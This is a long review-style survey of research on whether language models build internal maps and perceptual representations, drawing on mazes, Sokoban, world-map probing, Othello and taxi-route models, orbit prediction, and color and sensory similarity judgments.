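*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) also found a gap, but avoided this problem by using mazes with only one route and accepting any legal path to the goal. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, solved 70% of small mazes from a list of the open cells' coordinates, 53% from a description in words and 30% from a character grid. GPT-4o solved 15% from coordinates and 14% from grids. So the gap is real for some models, though probably smaller than Li and colleagues reported.

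The most likely cause is the column counting. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct text grids of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and asked what would happen if the player made a certain move. The model chose the right outcome 28.7% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Its score rose to 98.3% when the prompt replaced the grid with a statement of what was in the two cells ahead of the player, so it could apply the rules but could not reliably find those cells in the grid.

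This fits a broader pattern in which models do best when the text directly states the information needed to answer the question. An adjacency list works well for finding routes because it states which moves are possible. For questions about where one object lies relative to another, a character grid is often better than prose, as one of the training studies below found. High accuracy on lists is therefore evidence that a model can follow a procedure for finding routes, which it could do without an internal map of the maze. If a model has low accuracy on grids, it can't reliably extract the connections from a layout, but its activations may still contain spatial information. Testing for that would take probes.

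Li and colleagues also asked four questions in a row about distances in one maze, with the last identical to the first. Gemini-2.5-Flash repeated its whole search, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 often referred back to its earlier analysis. The researchers see the repetition as a sign that a model isn't accumulating knowledge of the maze. It is weak evidence for that, since repeating a reliable calculation is a good way to answer a repeated question.

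### In the head, in writing or with a program

Given a maze, a model can answer immediately, write out a search before answering, or write a program to do the search. All three can produce the same route, but they require different abilities.

Models usually do worst when they answer without reasoning first. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) showed GPT-5.5 pictures of 100 mazes, up to 13×13, and didn't let it use code or tools. With reasoning turned off, it solved 15, eight of them nearly empty mazes with a straight route. With a little reasoning it solved 92, and with more it solved 96. Since it read the eight easy pictures correctly either way, the reasoning must have helped mostly with finding the route. The text-only model Qwen3-8B showed a similar difference on Zhang and colleagues' single Sokoban moves, getting 85.7% right when it reasoned first and 22.3% when it didn't.

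When Rodríguez Salgado replaced the pictures with character grids, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 of the 100 mazes and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90. In their written reasoning, the models tried a path, hit a wall, backed up and tried another. Rodríguez Salgado describes this as breadth-first search in prose. The standard breadth-first algorithm visits all cells one move from the start, then all cells two moves away, and so on until it reaches the exit. In the maze above, it would visit (0,0), then (0,1), then (1,1), then both (1,2) and (2,1), and eventually find the exit seven moves from the start. The models' searches were less orderly, but they also had to consider many cells that were not on the route.

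A written search therefore gets longer as the maze grows. GPT-5.5 answered correctly on four of ten pictures of 20×20 mazes, and in three of those four the correct answer was that no route existed. Only two runs hit the limit on how much the model could write, although Rodríguez Salgado blames that limit for the failures. In three other runs, the model gave an incorrect path of the right length.

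A model can avoid this difficulty by writing a program. Breadth-first search takes about a dozen lines of Python, appears in many textbooks and solves a 1,000×1,000 maze as reliably as a 5×5 one. The model only has to recall the algorithm and put the maze into a form the program can read, and the computer then runs the search. This is useful, but it is little evidence of spatial reasoning. A search written out in text is better evidence because the model has to carry out every step itself, though it is still following a procedure. The best evidence for an internal map would be a correct answer without any written steps, which GPT-5.5 seldom gave with its reasoning turned off.

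Jiang and colleagues had a program walk along the corridors and back out of dead ends, while the model only chose a direction at each junction. GPT-4o's success rate on 7×7 mazes rose from 2% to 94%. Much of this improvement came from the program, because in a maze without loops, anything that backs out of dead ends and doesn't reenter them will eventually find the exit, even if it chooses at random. When GPT-4o had to handle the dead ends itself, with a prompt that did not identify the junctions, it solved only 8%.

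### What training adds

*AlphaMaze* (2025) describes how the AI company Menlo trained a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve 5×5 mazes, with each cell's walls described in text. The model first learned from 500,000 worked solutions. It then practiced on 10,000 mazes, with a reward of 2 points for a correct solution and up to 1.75 for using valid moves and the right format. Its scores rose steadily during this second stage. When Menlo skipped the worked solutions, the model produced rambling text until it reached its length limit.

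Menlo first added new tokens for walls and positions to the model's vocabulary, which worked poorly. The same training worked surprisingly well with mazes written in the model's existing tokens, perhaps because the model had already learned something about digits and words like "up". Menlo suggests that solving mazes this way indicates an understanding of visual concepts, but a text that states every wall is much closer to an adjacency list than to a picture. All the mazes were also the same size, and the follow-up *AlphaSpace* (2025) acknowledges that the method has trouble in larger and more complex environments.

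It would be more interesting if spatial training in one format helped in another. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the text-only model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,000 examples. One version learned to draw a character grid from a description such as "the lamp is above the chair". Another learned to read such grids and describe them, and a third learned both. None was trained to answer questions. The researchers then tested the models on three existing benchmarks that contain no grids, and the models answered without drawing any.

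| Training | StepGame (chains of directions) | bAbI task 19 (routes between places) | SpartQA (complex descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Drawing grids | 64.8% | 34.8% | 69.8% |
| Reading grids | 48.8% | 28.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 63.3% | 38.4% | 75.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that learning to draw layouts creates spatial understanding that transfers. The StepGame results are the best evidence for this, since drawing helped and reading hurt, although both versions trained on the same arrangements. The large gains on SpartQA are less convincing because reading helped as much as drawing, so the training may have taught something more general, such as how to handle this style of question. Training on 4,000 unrelated examples would have been a useful comparison.

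Before this training, the model was much better at using a grid than at drawing one. Asking it to draw a grid before answering lowered its accuracy on Huang and colleagues' own questions from 75.0% to 66.6%, because it usually drew the grid wrong. Giving it a correct grid along with the description raised its accuracy to 83.7%.

### From small maps to larger ones

Models trained on small mazes often fail on larger ones. Li and colleagues trained T5, an older text-only model, on 8,000 mazes of size 5×5. It solved 81% of new 5×5 mazes, but only 41% of 6×6 mazes and 9% of 9×9 mazes.

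Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, examined what makes the skill carry over. They used FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid to a treasure without falling into a hole. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 maps from 3×3 to 6×6 and tested it on maps up to 10×10. A large map can still have the treasure close to the player, so they also measured the distance between the start (s₁, s₂) and the goal (g₁, g₂):

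d = max(|s₁ − g₁|, |s₂ − g₂|).

In training, d was never more than 5. The results below are for maps written as lists of coordinates. Each row shows a version of the model that learned to write a different kind of reasoning before its answer.

| Reasoning before the answer | Map sizes from training | Larger maps | Larger maps with d ≥ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Comments on each move | 91% | 59% | 9% |
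| Coordinates after each move | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Comments and coordinates | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Steps of A*, a search algorithm | 98% | 89% | 74% |

The five versions look almost equally good on familiar sizes. At new distances, the versions that did not write down the updated position almost always failed, so they had not learned a general method. Format also mattered, since the model solved only 3% of the maps with d ≥ 6 when the maps were pictures and it wrote comments. Adding every shortest solution for the same 1,000 maps to the training data raised the 83% result to 91%.

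However, most of these maps had fairly simple routes. Neuhaus and colleagues counted the turns in each map's shortest route, using the lowest count when several routes tied for shortest. The route through the small maze at the start of this section has four turns. The A* version solved 11% of larger maps that required five turns and 1% of those that required eight. Even at sizes from training, it solved only 46% of the five-turn maps. Its ability carried over to new sizes and distances but not to winding routes, which were rare in training. When the researchers added 1,000 training maps whose shortest routes used all four directions, accuracy on larger maps of that kind rose from 17% to 55%.

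Training can also narrow what a model can do. Qwen3.5 2B, a newer and smaller model, solved 78% of the larger maps (d ≥ 6) before any FrozenLake training. After learning to write comments and coordinates, it solved only 50% of them, though it did about as well as before on the small maps. When it learned the A* steps instead, it solved 83% of the larger maps.

### What the strongest models still get wrong

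By November 2026, the best models had little trouble with ordinary mazes in either text or pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both accept images, on mazes written as character grids. GPT-6.1 solved 82% in a single response, and Gemini solved 99%. When they could make up to three moves at a time and then see the updated grid, they solved 96% and 100%. They scored about as well or better when given pictures. The best models therefore no longer show the collapse on character grids that Li and colleagues reported, though smaller open models still show something like it. Most 2025 models also failed on mazes larger than about 9×9. The best models probably no longer do, at least when the whole maze is visible, since Opus 4.7 had already solved 90 of 100 grids of up to 13×13.

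Planning is harder when a mistake is permanent. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner may be stuck, whereas someone in a maze can always walk back. Working from text, GPT-6.1 solved 66% of Sokoban levels in one response and Gemini solved 80%. GPT-6.1's success rate fell from 77% on levels with one box to 53% on levels with three. Seeing the board again after every few moves helped, but both models still failed 13% to 19% of levels, depending on the model and whether it saw text or pictures. Of those 140 failures, 131 ended with a push that made the level impossible to solve.

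Mazes with more complicated rules also remain difficult. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), a Claude, a Kimi and a Qwen model together solved 6 of 150 episodes in mazes that could include gates, switches and distractors. All six were in mazes with none of these features and a shortest solution of at most 45 actions. The models typically got about halfway. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), where mazes can contain keys, chests, pits and rivers, several weaker models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did no better than random wandering on mazes of 5×4 and larger. None of these results show which goal an agent would pursue in a maze on its own, because the prompt sets the goal, as in the drawing experiments.

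## Recovering maps of the Earth, a game board and a city

A maze prompt gives the model the layout, either all at once or step by step, but a question about whether a point on the Earth is land or sea does not. If a model's answers to such questions form a map, the map must come from what the model learned in training.

### One question per pixel

In August 2025, a blogger who signs as henry asked a wide range of language models such questions and drew a world map from each model's answers. Each prompt gave one latitude and longitude and told the model to reply only "Land" or "Water", as Willison (2025) describes in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*. Most of the maps used one point every two degrees, which takes 90 × 180 = 16,200 prompts per map. The prompts did not include the model's other answers, so it could not use them to keep a coastline connected.

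The brightness of each pixel came from the probabilities that the model gave to the two permitted answers:

b = p(Land) / (p(Land) + p(Water)).

Suppose that for 20° N, 10° E, a point in the Sahara, a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.60 and "Water" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The pixel gets 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, which indicates land with fair confidence. For models whose developers don't release these probabilities, henry usually asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" replies.

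In the text-only Qwen 2.5 family, larger models produced better maps. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters, answered "Land" almost everywhere. The 1.5-billion-parameter model put some land in the northeast quarter of the map and little in the southwest. The 7-billion-parameter model's map had smooth blobs, separate from Eurasia, roughly where the Americas and Oceania should be. Africa and South America became recognizable in larger models, and then the coastlines sharpened.

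Map quality depended on more than model size. A Qwen 2.5 model with extra training on code drew a much worse map than its general-purpose counterpart, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. GPT-4.1, which accepts images, drew one of the best maps, but the text-only Llama 3.1 405B drew one about as sharp.

### A map or a list of places

According to henry, the smaller models' errors are the best evidence that they have something like a map. A model that had only memorized where particular places are should show spots of land around big cities. The small models drew smooth ellipses instead, as if they had stored a compressed version of the continents. One skeptical reader replied that the training text must include huge numbers of coordinates, in encyclopedia articles and public databases such as GeoNames, and that the models had simply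 absorbed them.

Both explanations could be right, since the model could have learned from coordinates in its training data and stored them as a smooth map. Any small network that learns from scattered points on land and at sea will tend to fill the gaps smoothly. The ellipses are therefore evidence against word-for-word recall of individual entries, but they don't show that the model combined the coordinates with what it learned from prose about coasts, borders and voyages.

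One reader repeated the test with the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. A complex number c belongs to the set if you can start from 0 and repeatedly square the last result and add c without the results growing indefinitely. GPT-4o's picture had vertical bars in line with the largest parts of the set but very little else, although a longer prompt seems to have worked better. Many textbooks give the rule, but few texts list which points belong to the set, and applying the rule takes more steps than a model can write out in a one-token answer. The good maps of the Earth therefore probably depend on stored information about places rather than on a general ability to turn coordinates into a familiar shape.

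The other reader used what3words, which gives every small square of the Earth's surface an address of three unrelated words. GPT-5, even with web search, concluded that an address in Westminster, in central London, was probably in the sea. The addresses of neighboring squares have nothing in common, so a model can't fill gaps between known addresses as it can between known coordinates. But a model that relied on recall would also fail, because hardly any text lists these addresses.

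Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested fourteen models more systematically in *GPSBench*. Given coordinates, the models named the right country 59% to 97% of the time but the right city only 1% to 23% of the time. The researchers then shifted the coordinates at random, typically by up to about a kilometer, and accuracy hardly changed. This result only weakly supports their view that the models show real understanding, because a kilometer seldom moves a point out of its city, let alone its country. A model that looked up the nearest memorized place would also keep roughly the same accuracy.

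In their other, better test of memorization, they gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for the longitude. The models came within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time on average, and the best model 12.4%, so they had not memorized the database. The models also named the right city far more often in North America (14.7%) than in South Asia (2.6%), though their accuracy at pure calculation with coordinates varied little by region. Their maps are presumably most accurate for the places people have written about most, at least in the languages that dominate the training data.

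A model that has the coordinates of cities may not use them. Models tended to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is almost two degrees farther north. A model that read both cities' positions off an internal map would not make this mistake. When Truong and colleagues put the coordinates in the prompt, models got every question of this type right.

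### Reading places and dates from activations

Probes make it possible to look for a map without asking the model anything. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed the names of 39,585 places to text-only Llama 2 models, one name at a time, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Let A be the table of activations, with one row per place, and Y the table of true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is the set of weights W that minimizes

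‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted coordinates. The second keeps the weights small, which discourages the probe from memorizing its training examples. Because the probe only multiplies and adds, it has little ability to work out locations by itself.

The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model reached an R² of 0.91 on places the researchers had not used to fit it. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The same method gave 0.84 for the years when historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. More complicated probes did hardly any better.

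Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could succeed even if the model had no map. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies and put every town at its country's center. This would give a high score on a world map, but the geography would be in the probe rather than the model.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, which would be 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

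Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same analysis on static word vectors, an older and much simpler technique. Each word gets one fixed list of numbers summarizing which words appear near it, and no network processes the name. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for its coordinates. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, did as well as a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Llama 2 did better, but mostly at assigning places to the right country. All the methods ordered places poorly within countries.

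So a successful probe does not show that a model has done anything beyond recording which words occur together. But a text-only model may get its map from those records. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically that if place names occur together less often the farther apart the places are, their word vectors will form a curved sheet that resembles a map. The vectors would then encode real geography, so their origin in word co-occurrence is no reason to dismiss them.

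The shape a probe finds also depends on what the experimenter trains it to predict. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe produced a flat map, but a follow-up, *there is a globe in your llm*, trained a probe to predict positions in three dimensions and obtained a globe.

To find out whether a model uses such information, experimenters have to change it. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity rose or fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set that activity to different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work was written, the predicted decade changed. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron's information about dates, but the experiment covered only one neuron and a few works, and it didn't test information about places.

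### A board learned from lists of moves

The most convincing demonstration that a model uses an internal layout involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colors along several lines, and these colors can change many times in a game.

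*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model from scratch on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C4 or H6, and the model received each square as an arbitrary symbol. The training data did not state that C4 is next to C5, that there is a board, or that discs have colors. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second model was trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on games that did begin with C5 was 0.02%, so pure memorization cannot explain its accuracy.

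Linear probes trained to read the board from the activations always got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later explained why the linear probes did poorly in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model recorded squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of whoever was about to move, rather than as black, white or empty. Linear probes that used these labels worked well. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong labels.

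Li and colleagues then edited the board inside the model. They paused the model partway through its calculation, took the activations x, and chose an altered board B′ that differed from the current one in a single square. They repeatedly adjusted the activations to make the probe report B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers made similar changes in the later layers because the model otherwise partly restored the old board. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on B′, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted.

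Over 1,000 test cases, the unedited predictions contained 2.68 errors on average, and the edited ones 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Those boards could not have appeared in the training games, so the model was applying what it had learned about legal moves to combinations of discs from outside its training data. Few results on text-only models demonstrate generalization this clearly. It helps that a list of moves determines the board exactly, whereas prose about the Earth leaves out most of the coastline.

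### Good directions from a strange street map

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly while representing very little about the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

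They therefore looked for more demanding tests and tried them on three models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under randomly varied distances (to imitate traffic), and one from random walks. The first model found a shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations. For all three models, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

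The first new test used pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same turns are possible after either route, but the models often treated the two routes differently. The model trained on shortest routes was consistent in only 10% of the situations tested, and the one trained on random walks in 50%. The test was strict, since a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counted as a failure.

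Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's directions implied. Their program added a false street only when real ones couldn't account for a route. The maps still contained many streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the models made them, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the models' mistakes were not just occasional slips spread evenly over the city.

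Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
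| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance per turn puts a detour into roughly a third of rides. About a third of all rides failed, which suggests that one unexpected turn was usually enough to make the model fail. It had learned which turns follow one another on efficient routes, and a detour took it off those routes. The random-walk model was trained on routes that reached their destinations from all sorts of awkward places. It was also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million, so variety may not be the only reason it did better.

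The same pattern appeared in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li and colleagues' models by replacing 10% of moves with random legal ones. The model trained on random games still produced valid games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the model trained on at most about 140,000 championship games.

Later experiments suggest that the taxi models' trouble came partly from how they were trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that the original models were trained for only one pass through their data, which is generally not enough for performance to level off. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a model to predict several turns ahead made it more consistent and better at handling detours, though only at a detour rate of 1%.

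### Orbits without gravity

Learning a map is fairly modest compared with learning the laws that produce the data. Kepler accurately described the paths of the planets in the early 1600s, but Newton's law of gravitation later explained them and could be used to solve other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

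They trained a model on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A model that already represented masses and distances in this way should need few examples. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers had a program search for the formula that best fitted them, it found a different and nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

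Accurate prediction evidently did not require the law. In the simulations, the planets did not affect each other, so each followed a fixed ellipse. A model could continue that ellipse from earlier positions, as Kepler did, and the training task did not reward it for learning more than that.

The same study found something similar in Othello. A model trained to write out the whole board often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The model had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

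### Three meanings of having a map

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) found a highly accurate street map inside the random-walk taxi model. Probes could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. For 76.6% of streets, when the researchers inserted the representation of one intersection and gave the model a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other. For nearly every intersection, moving the taxi's encoded position next to its destination made the model finish the ride as if the taxi were there in at least one test ride.

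They attribute the bad directions to how the model stores its position. It represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Training includes very few long rides that are still far from their destination. On these rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a different one can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Removing this interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. In the test with pairs of routes, the activations correctly encoded the shared intersection even when the model failed. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, which makes many mix-ups harmless.

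Both groups can be right about this model, because "contains a map" can mean at least three things.

- *Decodable*: a probe can recover the layout from the activations.
- *Used*: changing the encoded layout or position changes the model's behavior in the way that the layout predicts.
- *Consistent under change*: the layout keeps guiding behavior correctly when conditions differ from those in training.

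Llama 2's world map can be decoded, but much of it can also be decoded from static word vectors, and the evidence that the model uses the map is weak. The Othello model trained on random games passes all three tests. The random-walk taxi model has a decodable map and uses it, but it can lose track of its position under unfamiliar conditions. Beckmann and colleagues did not run the same analysis on the two models trained on shortest routes, so those models' failures on detours could come from lacking a good map or just from losing track of their position sooner.

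The land-or-water maps show that models use stored geography to answer one kind of question. To test whether that geography is consistent, one reader proposed asking whether a point a given number of miles north and east of Paris is on land, then checking whether the same coastlines appear. If the answers come from a single internal map, they should not depend on the reference point, apart from arithmetic mistakes. The reader predicted that the map would be accurate near Paris and distorted farther away.

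## Judging colors, sounds and textures from words alone

Writers can state the latitude of Paris, but they can't put into words what orange looks like. They do reveal how orange relates to other colors, mostly without meaning to. They mention orange and red near fires and fruit, and blue near the sea. A model could learn from these patterns that orange resembles red more than blue.

### Similarity from word counts

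Suppose that in a small collection of texts, "red" occurs 8 times near "fire", 6 times near "fruit" and once near "sea". The counts for "orange" are 6, 8 and 1, and for "blue" they are 1, 2 and 9. If each list of counts is a vector, the similarity of two colors is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σₖ aₖbₖ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

For red and orange, the cosine is (48 + 48 + 1) / 101 ≈ 0.96. Each cell in the matrix below gives the cosine, followed by a rating from people who looked at the two colors. The counts and ratings are made up.

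| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 / 1 | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.31 / 0.20 |
| **Orange** | 0.96 / 0.80 | 1 / 1 | 0.33 / 0.10 |
| **Blue** | 0.31 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 1 / 1 |

Researchers often compare such matrices by rank order, using Kendall's τ. They check whether both matrices agree on which of two color pairs is more alike, for every two pairs:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons.

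Both matrices put red and orange closest together, but the word counts get wrong which of the two is closer to blue, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

Most of the useful links between colors and adjectives in real text are indirect. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan trained word vectors on fiction and used them to predict where people place colors on scales such as cold to hot. Removing every sentence that contained both a color and a word from one of the scales, such as "blue with cold", made no measurable difference to the predictions. They then asked people for a word that connects each color with each adjective, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Removing the sentences that contained the most common answers made the predictions much worse. This removed 31% of the text, but removing 80% by another rule worsened the predictions less, so the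 loss of text can't be the whole explanation. A model that learns this way combines many sentences, none of which has to state that blue is a cold color.

### The geometry of color

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared 18 common color words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance d between two colors reflects how different they look. They converted distance into similarity with

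s = exp(−0.001 d²),

which treats all very different colors as about equally unlike. They then took vectors for the same words from BERT and two similar text-only models, using simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", and compared the two matrices.

BERT's best layer reached τ = 0.24, and the correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colors. Violet, for example, was close to purple, lavender and pink in both matrices and far from olive and gray, but the order of colors within such clusters did not match reliably. Warm colors matched better than cool ones, and words that tend to occur in fixed phrases matched worse.

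However, the much simpler static word vectors reached 0.23. A linear probe that predicted CIELAB coordinates did much better, but BERT again added little over simpler methods. The variation the probe explained, minus what it explained with shuffled colors, was at most 0.76 for BERT, 0.72 for the static vectors and 0.70 to 0.72 for simple statistics about neighboring words. As with the map of the Earth, the patterns of which words occur together already contain much of the structure.

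### Turning the color space around

A model can also name a color from its RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue. Many web tables pair these codes with names, so a correct answer could come from memory alone. Patel and Pavlick (2022) designed a control for this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*.

In the compass-direction test, the prompt contained grids of zeros with a single 1, each labeled with a direction, followed by questions about directions not in the examples. Originally, a 1 at the top meant "north". In a rotated version, the top might be "east" and the right side "south". A model that uses the relations between the words should conclude that the bottom is "west", however its training text describes maps. In the color version, the researchers rotated all 367 colors within RGB space, which kept similar colors close together. Finally, they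 assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations.

The text-only GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had three attempts at each answer:

| Unseen concepts | Original | Rotated | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions (left, top and so on) | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colors | 34% | 36% | 13% |

Rotation did not hurt GPT-3's performance, so the model wasn't relying on a memorized table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same argument about the colors. But a model could also do well on the color test by repeating the name of the nearest color in the prompt, because the prompt always included the primary and secondary colors and the scoring accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". Its answers would often be right in the original and rotated versions and wrong in the random one. Patel and Pavlick found the same trends, with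 lower scores, when they required the exact name, which makes copying a less likely explanation. The compass results are more convincing because the prompt did not show the directions being tested.

The ability depended on scale. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, named colors correctly 19% of the time in the original version and 16% with random names.

### Pitch, taste and the sound of a trumpet

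Color is convenient to test because it has a numerical code. To cover more of the senses, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had three GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1 and compared the ratings with data from people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli. The table shows the best model for each kind of stimulus.

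| Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Colors | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Each prompt contained three human ratings as examples, too few to infer the rest from. Marjieh and colleagues also collected the pitch and consonant ratings themselves, so training data gathered earlier could not have included them.

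The score of 0.57 for consonants is about as high as a model could get, because when the researchers split the human raters into two halves, the halves correlated at only 0.46. For pitch, the halves correlated at 0.90.

The models score highest on stimuli that a number describes well. Given the loudness of two tones in decibels, a model can judge their similarity largely by subtraction. No such number exists for the difference between a trumpet and an oboe, and people rarely describe that difference in detail. Subtraction doesn't fully explain the pitch judgments, because the models rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do. Introductions to music theory explain why these notes sound similar, so the models could be recalling that from their training text.

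The researchers also tested color naming in two languages. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). When GPT-4 was given color codes for 330 samples, its most common answer was *siniy* for 18 of them and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. In English, it overused turquoise, choosing it for 46 samples, compared with 15 for people. GPT-4 received the same codes in both languages, so the language of the prompt must have partly determined where it drew the boundaries between colors.

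OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on images, but GPT-4 outperformed the older models by about as much on pitch, taste and consonants as on color. Marjieh and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to better training on text.

### What a flower is like to smell and to hold

Similarity ratings for isolated stimuli cover only a small part of what people know about an ordinary object. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used existing human ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered seven general features, such as pleasantness and concreteness, as well as six senses and actions with five parts of the body. For "flower", for example, a model had to rate how strongly people experience it by smelling and how much they experience it through movements of the torso.

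Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The four models reached that level in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. GPT-4 had all six successes for senses and actions. The text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM had none, and Gemini had none either, although it also learned from images.

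GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features related to vision. How strongly a feature relates to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in the gains, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that training on images helps. The evidence is suggestive, but the models in each pair differ in many other ways, and Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for color.

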